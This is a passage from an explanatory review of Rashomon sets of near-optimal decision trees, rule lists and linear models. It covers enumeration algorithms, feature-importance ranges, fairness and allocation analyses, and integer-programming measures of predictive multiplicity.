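| Dataset | Rows | Features | TreeFARMS | SORTD | RESPLIT | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s | 7 s | 12 s | 0.1 s |
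| Taxi | 1,224,158 | 27 | 13 s | 6 min | 32 s | 1 s |
| Covertype | 581,012 | 96 | – | 18 h | 2.8 h | 6 min |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | – | 34 h | 43 min | 35 s |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | – | – | – | 40 min |

On Churn, PRAXIS was about 3,500 times faster than SORTD and used 0.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 22. Churn has few rows, so most of the time and memory that exact enumeration needs there is due to its 472 features.

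Heile and colleagues measured PRAXIS's recall, the share of the Rashomon set it finds, on 22 datasets where an exact method could list the full set. They used five resampled versions of each dataset and two leaf penalties. Average recall was 100% in most cases, and the lowest average was 98.4%, on a dataset about online shopping.

If a set has a million trees, a recall of 98.4% leaves out 16,000. The missing trees are not a random sample, because PRAXIS tends to miss trees that contain a part its quick estimate gets wrong. The estimate looks further ahead than an ordinary greedy method, so PRAXIS would find both of the perfect trees for the 100 points in the first section, where the two features are useful only together. It is more likely to miss trees that depend on a combination of many features. As with a sample, the missing trees will rarely matter for an average, but a claim that no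 near-optimal tree has a certain property still needs an exact method.

Recall is also unknown for the hardest problems, such as Higgs, because nobody has a complete list of their near-optimal trees. It has been measured only on datasets that SORTD or TreeFARMS could finish. Recall of at least 99.7% on Churn is some evidence that the method works with large numbers of features.

### Numerical features

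TreeFARMS, SORTD, RESPLIT and PRAXIS require yes-or-no features. To use someone's age, an analyst first has to turn it into questions such as "aged 25 or under?" Using only a few cut-offs per feature keeps the search manageable, but the resulting list of trees is complete only for trees that use those cut-offs. Including every possible cut-off can add thousands of features.

*ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presented the first enumeration algorithm that uses the order of the cut-offs. Anyone aged 25 or under is also aged 30 or under, so neighbouring cut-offs divide the data in almost the same way. When the cut-off moves, only the people between the old and new positions change branches. If the subtrees stay the same, each of these people can add or remove at most one error.

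When one cut-off fails, the algorithm can often rule out many neighbouring cut-offs too. Suppose the limit is 75 and the best trees with a certain cut-off score 85, where lower is better. Trees with another cut-off that moves eight people to the other branch must score at least 85 − 8 = 77, so the algorithm can reject that cut-off without building any trees. If a cut-off moves 12 people, the score could be as low as 73, so the algorithm has to check it further.

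In tests with trees of depth five, Heile and colleagues gave the older algorithms a separate yes-or-no feature for every possible cut-off. On the bicycle rentals, which have only 279 cut-offs, the exact version of ArborEnum took 23 minutes and SORTD took 24 hours. On Adult, which has about 27,000 cut-offs, ArborEnum took 39 hours and none of the older methods finished within the limit of 100 hours and 128 gigabytes. The exact version of ArborEnum did not finish on a credit dataset with about 175,000 cut-offs.

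ArborEnum can also use quick estimates, as PRAXIS does. The fastest version took about a minute on the credit data. Two of the three approximate versions had an average recall of at least 94.5% on each of the 20 datasets. But where the exact version had not finished, Heile and colleagues could measure recall only against the best list available.

Another version of ArborEnum starts with few or no cut-offs and gradually adds more, so a user can stop at any time. On eight datasets, it usually found the important features early. The number of people with conflicting predictions took longer to stabilize, which suggests that an analysis with a few coarse cut-offs can understate predictive multiplicity.

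### Why depth remains a problem

Most of these experiments stop at a depth of five. Allowing a fifth question on each path multiplies the number of possible subsets at the lowest level by about six with 20 features, which is manageable, but by 187 with 472 features. Heile and colleagues also tried a depth of seven on several datasets. PRAXIS finished in 11 seconds, while SORTD had not finished after 150 hours.

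Better programming can postpone this difficulty but probably can't remove it. Finding even one optimal tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Bonasera and Pisinger (2026), in *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization*, trace this result to a 1976 proof by Hyafil and Rivest. Listing every near-optimal tree exactly includes finding the best one, so it is at least as hard. PRAXIS can be fast on large problems without contradicting the proof because it isn't guaranteed to find the best tree or all the others. Bonasera and Pisinger's own method checks a business decision against all near-optimal regression trees without listing them.

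The problem is hard in the worst case, but real datasets are often much easier. Arslan and colleagues note that recent algorithms typically find the best small tree for a real dataset within seconds. A larger leaf penalty also helps because it makes unfinished trees exceed the threshold sooner.

The number of near-optimal trees sets a separate limit. Even if an algorithm wasted no time, writing out 10¹² trees at a million per second would take more than 11 days. Storing the trees in groups avoids writing them all out, but any analysis that has to examine each tree individually must still go through all of them.

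### Rule lists and rule sets

Complete enumeration began slightly earlier for rule lists, which are simpler than trees because they don't branch. Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, extended a program that finds the best rule list so that it returns all the good ones. Their algorithm, CorelsEnum, builds each list one rule at a time and counts the errors among the people its rules already cover. Later rules can't correct those errors, so if there are too many, the algorithm abandons the list and all its continuations. It stores only the list it is working on, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of lists it finds.

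CorelsEnum took 1,058 seconds to find 23,354 lists on COMPAS, each with up to two rules and a default prediction. An earlier method, which reruns the optimiser for each new list, had found only 40 when it was stopped after about 6,000 seconds. This is a weak test of the pruning, however, because Mata and colleagues used 64 possible conditions, which allow at most 32,768 lists of the maximum length, and a tolerance wide enough to admit most of them.

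A rule list is a simpler kind of decision tree, in which every question has a leaf on at least one side. Heile and colleagues prove that a modified PRAXIS finds every near-optimal rule list, even when its estimates are approximate. For rule sets, Ciaperoni and colleagues offer an exhaustive search as well as the sampling methods in the previous section. They argue that the full list of near-optimal rule sets is often redundant, and that a representative sample or an estimate of how many there are is enough for many purposes.

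## What can be read off a complete set?

Once every near-optimal tree is stored, an analyst can search the trees like rows in a table. Xin and colleagues did this with the Monk2 dataset, after keeping only the best tree for each combination of features. They looked up the ten best trees, the five smallest with an accuracy above 70%, and the trees that split on a square head but not on a round head or a red jacket. The ten best trees had quite different structures, and the good trees did not all split on the same feature first.

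A sample could supply such examples too but, as with conflicting predictions, it can't support a claim about every good tree.

### How important is a feature?

Equally good models can rely on different features, so Fisher and colleagues proposed reporting a feature's importance as a range, from the lowest to the highest reliance on that feature among all models in the Rashomon set. They named this range model class reliance.

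For the swapping test mentioned earlier, Xin and colleagues pair each data point in the first half of the dataset with one in the second half, exchange the feature's values within each pair, and calculate

reliance = (error after swapping + λ × leaves) / (original error + λ × leaves).

With a λ of 0.01, a tree with four leaves and an error of 26% has a penalized error of 0.26 + 0.04 = 0.30. If swapping a feature's values raises the error to 40%, the penalized error becomes 0.44, and the tree's reliance on that feature is 0.44 / 0.30, or about 1.47. A tree that never uses the feature has a reliance of exactly 1.

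If the highest value in the range is close to 1, the feature is unimportant to every good tree. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good tree relies on the feature. A lowest value of 1 usually means that some good tree doesn't depend on the feature, but discarding it along with others may still be unsafe. If two features carry the same information, each has a lowest value of 1 because a tree can use the other one, but removing both could make every tree much less accurate.

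The four linear classifiers for the 100 points have no such range of reliance. Shuffling either feature at random makes each classifier wrong on half the points on average, twice the original 25%. Reliance is therefore about 2 for both features in all four models, even though any two models give opposite predictions for half the points. Predictive multiplicity can be severe even when it is clear which features matter.

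With the full list of trees, we can find the range of reliance on a variable by calculating each tree's reliance and taking the minimum and maximum. Earlier methods could find the minimum for linear models with a convex loss, but trees have no similar shortcut for the minimum or the maximum.

Xin and colleagues computed exact ranges for how much good trees rely on each feature in COMPAS and the bar-coupon data, with a leaf penalty of 0.01 and a tolerance of 5%. On COMPAS, the features about prior offences generally had high maximums, so some good trees rely on them heavily, though not necessarily all. The data record prior offences as four yes-or-no features (none, one, two to three, more than three), and a tree that uses one gains less from the others. Each of the four could therefore have a wide range even if every good tree used the person's record in some form. Swapping all four together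 would test whether every good tree does.

On the bar-coupon data, two features, going to bars one to three times and going four to eight times, had a higher minimum and a higher maximum importance than the rest. Xin and colleagues conclude that these are the most important features in all the good trees, which makes sense for predicting who accepts a bar coupon. But a higher minimum and maximum don't prove this. If one feature's importance ranges from 1.2 to 1.6 and another's from 1.0 to 1.3, a particular tree might still rely more on the second. Proving it requires either ranges that don't overlap or a comparison of the features within each tree, which the full list also allows.

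Arslan and colleagues measure a feature's importance differently. They remove the feature, list the best trees again and see how much the objectives worsen. With the 100 best trees, having more than three prior offences was especially important on COMPAS, as was an external estimate of credit risk on FICO. A feature with a good substitute scores low on this measure because the new trees can use the substitute instead. A later section considers whether 100 trees are enough for such rankings.

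### Switching to another measure of accuracy

Training error can be misleading when one outcome is rare. If 20% of borrowers default, a tree with a single leaf that predicts repayment for everyone is 80% accurate but misses every default. Its balanced error, the average of the error rates for the two outcomes, is (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%.

Xin and colleagues prove that a large enough Rashomon set based on training error contains every tree that is near-optimal on balanced error. An analyst who has listed such a set can find those trees without a new search.

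The proof compares how the two measures weight mistakes. Training error is 0.8 times the error rate among people who repay plus 0.2 times the error rate among defaulters, while balanced error weights each rate by 0.5. Each weight in training error is at most 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times the corresponding weight in balanced error, so a tree's training error is at most 1.6 times its balanced error. Adding the same leaf penalty to both preserves the inequality. In general, the factor is twice the share of the more common outcome.

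Suppose an analyst wants every tree with a balanced objective of at most 0.20. These trees all have an ordinary objective of at most 1.6 × 0.20 = 0.32, so the analyst can list all trees up to that bound, calculate the balanced objective for each and keep those at or below 0.20 without missing any.

This can require a very large set. With a leaf penalty of 0.01, the single-leaf tree has an ordinary objective of 0.21, so a threshold of 0.32 means a tolerance of at least 52%. If the two outcomes are equally common, the two measures are identical, so the factor is 1 and no extra tolerance is necessary. The guarantee requires the most extra tolerance when one outcome is much more common than the other, which is also when balanced error is most useful.

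Xin and colleagues prove a similar result for the F1-score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model finds. If 1 minus the F1-score replaces training error in the objective, then for any δ below about 0.41, every tree scoring at most δ also scores at most 2δ / (1 + δ) on the ordinary objective. A set built with that ordinary threshold therefore includes all of these trees. When δ is 0.20, the threshold is 0.33. Xin and colleagues also give another threshold, which can be lower when positive cases are rare.

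Experiments show that the choice of measure can change which tree is best. In one example, a single leaf had the best ordinary objective, but a tree with six leaves had the best balanced objective. Many other trees in the set also beat the single leaf on the balanced objective.

### Deleting some of the data

Suppose a lender has to delete ten of its 1,000 records. The best tree for the remaining 990 may differ from the old one, but Xin and colleagues prove that it is in the Rashomon set for the full data if

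ε ≥ 2|K| / (n × Obj(best)),

where |K| is the number of deleted rows, n is the original number and Obj(best) is the best objective on the full data. If that objective is 0.30, deleting 1% of the rows requires a tolerance of 0.02 / 0.30, or about 0.067.

The factor of two arises because any tree's objective can change by up to 0.01 when 1% of the rows are deleted, and by up to 0.01 again when they are restored. The old best tree, at 0.30 on the full data, has an objective of at most 0.31 on the remaining rows, so the new best tree does too. Restoring the ten rows raises the new tree's objective to at most 0.32, which is 6.7% above 0.30.

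The same list contains the best tree whichever ten of the 1,000 rows the lender deletes, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose them. To find the best tree, the lender rescores every tree on the remaining rows and picks the one with the lowest objective. A second theorem covers near-optimal trees. For the list to include every tree within 5% of the new best, the original tolerance has to be about 12%.

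A sample can't support this claim, because the new best tree may be missing from it, and rescoring the sampled trees wouldn't reveal that.

For a single deletion, fitting a new optimal tree is usually simpler. The list is more useful for testing many deletions, for example to see whether a result depends on any small group of people. The list only works for small deletions, because removing 10% of the rows in this example would require a tolerance of 67%.

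Xin and colleagues removed 1% of the rows from several datasets, choosing people who shared a characteristic, such as frequent visits to expensive restaurants. Trees that did well on the full data usually still did well, although the best tree sometimes changed. They take this as evidence that near-optimal trees are robust, but the evidence is fairly weak because deleting 1% of the rows can't change any tree's objective by more than 0.01.

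### Choosing a fairer model

In American law, a lender whose model approves one group less often than another can defend the model as a business necessity. Dai and colleagues explain that the lender may still be liable if someone shows that a less discriminatory model would meet the same need. Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but Dai and colleagues argue that the law has not changed. With a complete set, one can determine whether a fairer model exists, at least for one class of models and one tolerance.

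Arslan and colleagues searched the ten million best trees of depth four or less for equality of opportunity, which compares two groups' true-positive rates (the share of people with a positive outcome for whom the tree predicts one). They then picked out the trees that no other tree beat on both accuracy and fairness. Their program lists trees from best to worst, so they can find these trees in one pass by keeping each tree whose gap between the groups is smaller than that of every tree before it.

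This approach can handle a new criterion without a new optimisation algorithm. But the search covers only the ten million trees, and a tree ranked below them might have a smaller gap.

Dai and colleagues measured how much an intentional search gains over choosing a good model at random. Their set contains every possible list of predictions whose expected accuracy is within the tolerance of the best possible rule's. To draw random members, they started from the best rule and went through the people repeatedly. For each person, they tossed a coin to decide whether to reverse the prediction, but only if the reversal would keep expected accuracy within the tolerance.

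To find the fairest member, they looked for the reversals that would equalise the share of positive predictions in the two groups with the least loss of accuracy. Suppose a lender approves 60% of 400 applicants in group A and 50% of 100 applicants in group B. Approving one more person in B narrows the gap by a full percentage point, while refusing one more in A narrows it by only a quarter of a point. Approving ten more applicants in B therefore closes the gap. If each of the ten has a 45% chance of repaying, each reversal lowers the expected number of correct predictions by 0.1. Together they lower it by one in 500, or 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

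On German Credit and a dataset of health records, the fairest member had no gap at a tolerance below half a percentage point. On Adult, a dataset about income, closing the gap took a tolerance of slightly more than two points. Randomly chosen members were far less fair at the same tolerance. Trying many random models and keeping the fairest had mixed results across the three datasets. It helped on German Credit, where the fairest 2.5% of draws had gaps at least 46% smaller than the best rule's at a tolerance of two points.

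These figures are the most that a search could achieve, because ordinary training can't reach every member of this set. The method also uses group membership to decide whose prediction to reverse, and legal scholars disagree about when that is allowed. With a complete list of trees, an analyst can leave group membership out of training and use it only to compare the finished models. Dai and colleagues note that repeated random sampling has the same advantage, but it may miss the fairest tree.

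### When places are scarce

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Allocation Multiplicity* that a decision-maker with a fixed number of places to fill should not rely on the Rashomon set to find alternative selections. Many different selections of people would be equally useful, and near-optimal models may lead to only a few of them.

They define the utility of a selection as the share of selected people who are qualified. If n′ of n candidates are qualified, and k′ of the k people selected are qualified, the number of selections with the same utility is

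C(n′, k′) × C(n − n′, k − k′).

If six of ten candidates are qualified, there are 15 × 4 = 60 ways to fill five places with four qualified people and one unqualified person. If 50 of 100 candidates are qualified, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways to fill 25 places with exactly 21 qualified people.

Jain and colleagues tested the argument on hospital data. In one set of simulations, a programme had places for 250 of 1,000 patients. Patients counted as qualified if they would have at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year, and 32% were qualified. The researchers produced near-optimal models in four ways, including training on resampled data and changing the features, and gave the places to the patients with the highest predicted chance of qualifying. About 87% of those selected were qualified.

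Many of the models selected the same patients, so the hospital had fewer options than models. One method produced 999 near-optimal neural networks but only 54 different selections. Depending on the method, 15–30% of qualified patients were not in any selection. If the hospital had drawn at random from all the selections with the same utility, each qualified patient would have had about a 68% chance of being selected.

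The selected black patients were also sicker than the selected white patients, which suggests that black patients had to be sicker to get a place. In the fairest selection from each method, black patients had 12–19% more chronic illnesses on average than white patients. There was an equally useful selection in which they had 14% fewer.

The comparison relies on hindsight, however, because the hospital could choose from all the equally useful selections only if it already knew who would become ill. Jain and colleagues accept that decision-makers often lack this information, and suggest collecting better data or holding a lottery weighted by the models' predictions.

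They report that average utility barely changed between the selection a model ranked first and the one it ranked 10,000th, and they take this as evidence that a lottery might reduce utility only slightly. But 250 × 750 = 187,500 selections differ from the first by a single patient, so the top 10,000 probably differ only in a few borderline patients. A lottery that gave a real chance to the patients whom no model selected could reduce utility much more.

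Jain and colleagues attribute the missing selections partly to incomplete sampling, which enumerating every model would eliminate. They also attribute them to always choosing the people with the highest scores and to data that lead every model to rate some qualified patients as unqualified. A complete set would not remove those two causes.

### Reconciling conflicting predictions

A lender that doesn't want to choose among conflicting models can average their predictions or take a majority vote. Either method gives each applicant one answer, but the models still conflict. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes three ways to reduce the conflict by changing the models' predictions. All three use validation data (labelled cases held back from training).

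**Outlier correction** treats a label as an outlier if it is positive but the good models' average predicted probability is very low, or negative but that average is very high. The method flips outlying labels in the training data, after which the user can retrain the models. In the validation data, it replaces them with the average prediction.

**Local patching** corrects one model at a time. For each new case, it finds the most similar validation cases and checks whether the model's predictions for them are mostly too low or too high. If most are too low, it raises the new prediction by the average shortfall of the low ones. It cancels the change if the same shift would increase the model's squared error on the similar cases.

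This correction can overshoot. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability to a new case and to five similar ones, four of which turned out positive. The average shortfall among those four is 50 points, so the correction raises the new case's prediction to 100%, although 80% would fit the five cases better.

**Pairwise reconciliation** starts with the two models whose predictions differ most on average. It finds the validation cases where one model's probability is clearly higher than the other's, and corrects whichever model has the larger squared error on those cases. It adds the same amount to each of that model's predictions there:

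shift = w × (average outcome − average prediction) + (1 − w) × (average of all models − average prediction),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the less accurate model predicts 60% on average for these cases, 35% of them are positive and the average over all the models is 45%. With w = 0.5, the shift is 0.5 × (−25) + 0.5 × (−15) = −20 points, which lowers the model's average prediction to 40%. The method accepts the shift only if it reduces the squared error by enough, and applies it to new cases where the two models differ in the same direction. It then moves on to other pairs until the models nearly agree or no further correction helps.

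This method builds on a 2023 proposal by Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, who observed that when two models differ substantially on a group of cases, at least one of them can be improved on that group.

Haghighat and colleagues tested the methods on the 25 best models from a mixed pool of logistic regressions, tree ensembles and neural networks. They counted two models as disagreeing about a case if their probabilities differed by more than five percentage points. The table shows the percentage change in disagreement relative to the original models, and the percentage change in accuracy relative to those models' averaged prediction. The Folk Mobility dataset is about whether people move home, and Folk Travel is about how long they travel.

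| Dataset | Disagreement, pairwise only | Disagreement, all three methods | Accuracy, pairwise only | Accuracy, all three methods | Accuracy, best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −99.7% | −98.8% | +0.28% | +0.25% | +0.37% |
| COMPAS | −99.8% | −99.0% | −0.73% | −0.74% | +0.43% |
| Folk Mobility | −90.5% | −87.7% | +0.99% | +0.91% | −0.06% |
| Folk Travel | −96.1% | −95.6% | +2.58% | +2.42% | +2.61% |

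Pairwise reconciliation removed most of the disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy. The best single model was still more accurate than the reconciled predictions on three of the four datasets. The average gap between the highest and lowest probability for a case fell by 70–90%, less than pairwise disagreement did.

Local patching alone reduced disagreement by 19–40% but lowered accuracy on all four datasets. Haghighat and colleagues suspect that five similar cases were too few. They recommend combining patching with reconciliation, because reconciliation can't correct a mistake that all the models share. They also report that patching brings predictions closer to the outcomes of similar people. However, they measure closeness by the average absolute gap between a probability and the outcomes, which favors extreme predictions. If 80% of similar people have a positive outcome, predicting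 100% scores better than predicting 80%. Majority voting, which also tends to produce extreme values, beat every version of patching on this measure.

Nobody has yet shown that reconciliation works on a complete Rashomon set. A set of a million trees has about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, too many to compare repeatedly. The corrected models are also no longer simple trees, although Haghighat and colleagues suggest training one interpretable model to imitate their combined predictions.

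Reconciliation also leaves the original models in the Rashomon set. An applicant denied a loan based on the reconciled models could still point to a near-optimal tree that would have approved it. Haghighat and colleagues would answer that the reconciled prediction is harder to challenge because the method corrected the models where the validation data showed errors. That is a good reply if the tree predicts poorly for people like the applicant, but a weak one if it predicts their outcomes as well as the reconciled models do.

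## When can one do without the full list?

A Rashomon set of linear classifiers is usually infinite, so it can't be listed in full. Marx and colleagues still computed exact ambiguity and discrepancy for such sets. Both measures depend only on extreme models, such as the near-optimal classifier that changes the most predictions, and an optimiser can search for such a model without listing the rest.

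Someone with a single question of this kind doesn't need a list. For some other questions, a small part of the set gives nearly the same answer as the whole. With neural networks, people can only get a small part of the set.

### Two integer programs

Marx and colleagues write each search as an integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their first program finds the near-optimal classifier that disagrees most with the baseline. It chooses the new classifier's weights and, for each person i, a variable aᵢ that is 1 if the two classifiers agree about that person and 0 if not. It minimises the sum of the aᵢ.

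A constraint for each person links aᵢ to the weights:

M × aᵢ ≥ γ + f₀(xᵢ) × s(xᵢ)

Here f₀(xᵢ) is the baseline's prediction, written as +1 or −1, and s(xᵢ) is the new classifier's total, which is above zero for a positive prediction. The margin γ is a tiny number such as 0.0001, and M is large enough for the constraint to hold whenever aᵢ is 1. If the classifiers agree, the right-hand side is positive, so aᵢ must be 1. If they disagree by at least the margin, the right-hand side is zero or negative, which allows aᵢ to be 0, and the minimisation then sets it to 0.

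Another constraint keeps the new classifier in the Rashomon set. Reversing a prediction adds a mistake if the baseline was right and removes one if it was wrong, so the program requires

(correct predictions reversed) − (mistakes reversed) ≤ θ × n.

With 1,000 people and a tolerance of 0.01, the new classifier may make at most ten more mistakes than the baseline. It can still reverse 170 of the baseline's predictions, for example 90 that were right and 80 that were wrong. The 17% discrepancy on COMPAS has roughly these proportions.

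Discrepancy is the share of people for whom aᵢ is 0 in the solution. This value is exact because the search covers every linear classifier except any whose totals fall within the tiny margin around zero.

The second program runs once for each person. It finds the most accurate linear classifier that reverses the baseline's prediction for that person. If that classifier is within the tolerance, the person's prediction is ambiguous. Otherwise, no linear classifier within the tolerance reverses the prediction. Ambiguity is the share of people whose predictions are ambiguous.

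With A as the baseline, four runs are enough for the 100 points, one per group, because all the points in a group have the same features. Each run finds the most accurate classifier that reverses A's prediction for its group. This is D for the group with neither feature, B for the group with only feature 1, C for the group with only feature 2, and any of the three for the group with both. B, C and D all have an error of 25%, the same as A, so ambiguity is 100% even at a tolerance of zero.

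The second program doesn't use the tolerance, so its results can be used to compute ambiguity at any tolerance. Suppose the baseline's error is 32.7%, and the best opposing classifiers for five people have errors of 32.7%, 33.0%, 33.5%, 34.0% and 36.0%. Three of the five predictions are ambiguous at a tolerance of one percentage point, and four at two points. The first program uses the tolerance, so it has to run again for each new value, though it can start from the previous solution.

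### Stopping early

Solvers for integer programs use branch and bound, which divides the possible solutions into groups and discards a group once it provably contains nothing better than the best solution so far. At any moment, the solver has a proven limit on how much better any other solution could be than its current best, and when that limit reaches zero, the current best is optimal.

A solver that runs out of time still gives a lower and an upper bound on discrepancy. Suppose it has found a near-optimal classifier that disagrees with the baseline on 150 of 1,000 people, and has proved that none disagrees on more than 200. Discrepancy is then between 15% and 20%.

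For ambiguity, the limits apply to each person separately. Suppose a classifier qualifies if its error is at most 33.7%. A person's prediction is ambiguous if the solver has found an opposing classifier with an error of 33.5%, even if a more accurate one exists. The prediction is not ambiguous if the solver has proved that every opposing classifier has an error of at least 34%. If the best opposing classifier found has an error of 35% but the proven minimum is only 33%, the case stays open. Counting all open cases as unambiguous gives a lower limit on ambiguity, and counting them all as ambiguous gives an upper limit.

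Time can be short because the second program has to run for each person. The COMPAS training set for any rearrest had about 4,300 people, so the six-hour limit allowed about five seconds each. The largest of the eight datasets had about 92,000 people, which allowed about a quarter of a second each. People with identical features can share a run, and a classifier found for one person is often a good starting point for the next.

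The results are also of little use for other questions. A different baseline changes both programs, and the second must be run again for each new applicant. The programs can prove that some good classifier would reverse a prediction, but they can't count models, so they can't show what share of good classifiers would. Conflict ratios and self-consistency therefore still require a list or a sample.

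### The fairest good model

Optimisation can also find the extremes of other properties. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, calls such methods "enumeration-free". Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, use one to measure how fair or unfair a good model can be. They first find the lowest possible training error and then solve

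minimise gap(f), subject to L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ and size(f) ≤ α,

where gap(f) is one group's share of positive predictions minus another's, and α is a limit on the size of the model. Maximising the gap instead gives the other end of the range. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, every good model of that kind favours the same group. A company could use such a result to argue that no less discriminatory model would meet its needs, which a sample of models could never prove.

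Langlade and colleagues tried this on scoring systems and on decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees with branches that can rejoin. They found that some models within 1% of the best training accuracy clearly favoured a protected group, while others clearly disadvantaged it. Strict limits on model size narrowed this range and sometimes harmed particular subgroups more than others.

One of their scoring systems predicts that a credit card customer will default if the customer's points add up to more than ten. Each of two recent payment delays adds five points, and being female adds two. The system therefore predicts default for a woman with both delays and nothing else on her record, who scores 12, but not for a man with the same record, who scores exactly ten. Overall, it predicts default for women only 4.6 percentage points more often than for men. A lender might accept that gap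 but object to adding points for being female, and would then have to add a constraint and solve the problem again.

Singh and Castillo built on this framework to search for the Catalan prison models. Age, sex and nationality gave them eight groups, so comparing every pair would have taken 28 comparisons for each kind of error. They tracked only the highest and lowest error rates instead, because the difference between them is always the largest gap between any two groups.

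*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) points out that methods that avoid enumeration work only for particular properties and classes of model. Many earlier ones also replaced training error with a smooth substitute. Langlade and colleagues say this tends to understate the size of the Rashomon set and the range of fairness among its models.

For one criterion chosen in advance, optimisation is usually the better tool. It works on classes too large to list and can prove that no near-optimal model meets the criterion. The full list is worth computing when people expect to think of new criteria after seeing some of the models, or when nobody can write the criterion as a formula, as when a doctor wants a tree that "makes sense".

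### The best hundred trees

An incomplete list can also be useful. PRAXIS, from Heile and colleagues, finds nearly all the near-optimal trees with a small fraction of the usual computing resources, and SORTD can stop after finding any number of the best trees.

*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) offers the same option for sparse linear models, such as Breiman's regressions with five of 30 variables. All models that use the same variables count as one entry, scored by the best of them, so the collection is finite. The user can ask for only the best N entries. The search then discards a group of entries once it can prove that none is better than the Nth-best found so far. If N or fewer entries are within the tolerance, the result is the complete set. Otherwise it is guaranteed to be the best N, but the user doesn't learn how many others qualify.

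Arslan and colleagues tested whether a short list of trees is enough to rank features by how much the best trees worsen without them. For 29 datasets, they compared the rankings from the best tree and from the 100 best trees with the ranking from the 10,000 best. They used trees of depth four with a leaf penalty of 0.01, and repeated the comparison on 20 random resamples of each dataset.

They scored agreement in two ways. The Jaccard index compares the five most important features on each list by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Kendall's τ compares the complete rankings, and is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

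| Agreement with the 10,000 best trees | Best tree only | 100 best trees |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index of at least 0.8 for the top five features | 19 of 29 datasets | 26 of 29 datasets |
| Kendall's τ of at least 0.7 for the full ranking | 5 of 29 datasets | 17 of 29 datasets |

The first threshold is fairly strict. Two lists of five features that differ in one feature have an index of 4/6, or 0.67. If the reported scores are averages over the 20 resamples, a score of 0.8 requires the lists to match exactly in at least eight of them. A τ of 0.7 means that the two rankings put about 85% of all pairs of features in the same order.

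A hundred trees were therefore usually enough to identify the leading features, but they did not reproduce the full ranking to this standard on 12 of the 29 datasets. The best tree alone often gave the same top five, which suggests the leading features were not hard to find.

The 10,000 trees were not a complete set either. Monk2, for instance, has about 100 million trees within 10% of the best at the same leaf penalty. The 10,000 best leave out trees near the edge of the tolerance, which might depend on other features. The test also measured how far a whole group of objectives rises, which is a kind of average, so it doesn't show that 100 trees would recover the lowest and highest reliance on a feature. One unusual tree can determine either.

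### Small but varied collections

Frohnapfel and colleagues tested a method that takes less computation. They trained a few hundred models in varied ways, kept the good ones, and compared the results with complete lists from TreeFARMS on COMPAS, the European Social Survey, and a dataset about students who drop out.

They varied the depth, the splitting rule and the random seed, and trained each tree on a random resample one fifth the size of the training data. For a fair comparison, they scored these trees the same way TreeFARMS does. A tree qualified if its score was within 0.05 of the best one TreeFARMS had found. On COMPAS, 500 such trees gave an ambiguity of 48.0%, compared with 52.0% for the complete set of more than two million.

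The 500 trees are at most 0.025% of the set, yet they revealed about 92% of the conflicts, probably because so many trees make the same predictions. They still missed conflicts for about four in every 100 people, and one could not have identified those people from the 500 trees alone.

For higher levels of conflict, such as the share of people on whom at least a tenth of the models dissent, the small collections gave values that were too high on COMPAS and the student data and tended to be too low on the European survey. Frohnapfel and colleagues explain that TreeFARMS counts every tree equally, while ordinary training favours trees that people would be likely to produce. The latter weighting may be more relevant to a company that wants to know how its own retrained models would differ.

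In a 2020 study, by contrast, a pool of 1,100 linear classifiers gave an ambiguity of 10%, when the exact value was 44%. Both studies used ordinary ambiguity, so the definition of the measure can't explain the difference, but the studies differed in many other ways.

| | Marx and colleagues | Frohnapfel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Linear classifiers with 18 features | Sparse trees with 12 yes-or-no features |
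| What varied | Two penalties | Depth, splitting rule, seed and training data |
| Tolerance | 0.01 | 0.05, including the leaf penalty |
| Baseline | Different for the pool and the exact value | The same for both |

How the models are made to differ probably matters a lot. In another experiment, Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 253 trees in each of six ways to predict employment from American census data. The trees trained on identical data revealed the fewest conflicts. Leaving one of the 13 features out of each tree also worked poorly, while resampling the data or adding a little noise did about as well as collecting new data each time. Resampling also helped in nearly all their tests on other datasets and with other kinds of model, including logistic regression. Every model in the 2020 pool was trained on the same data, so resampling would probably have narrowed the pool's gap, though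 neither study shows by how much.

Whether one needs the full list may also depend on the kind of model. Reversing a tree's prediction for one person usually reverses it for everyone in the same leaf, so many trees can reveal the same conflict. Adjusting a linear classifier with 18 features can reverse its prediction for that person and very few others, so a search not aimed at that person can easily miss the adjusted classifier.

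Finally, the larger tolerance makes conflicts easier to find. The best COMPAS tree had three leaves and an accuracy of 65.4%, so a three-leaf tree with an accuracy of 60.4% still counted as near-optimal. The employment experiment used a tolerance of ten percentage points. A fair test of the shortcut would train a pool of linear classifiers on resampled data and compare the pool with the integer programs at a tolerance of one point.

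Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend the shortcut partly because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for specific persons. They argue that conflict between good models is one way to measure that accuracy.

### Ellipsoids for additive models

An additive model calculates a separate contribution from each feature and adds the contributions together. One curve might show how risk changes with age and another how it changes with income. If the analyst divides each feature into ranges, the model becomes a list of coefficients, one per range.

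When such a model predicts probabilities, its logistic loss isn't exactly quadratic, but it is nearly so close to the minimum. Let ω̂ be the best coefficients and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss there, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Then

L(ω̂ + δ) ≈ L(ω̂) + ½ δᵀHδ,

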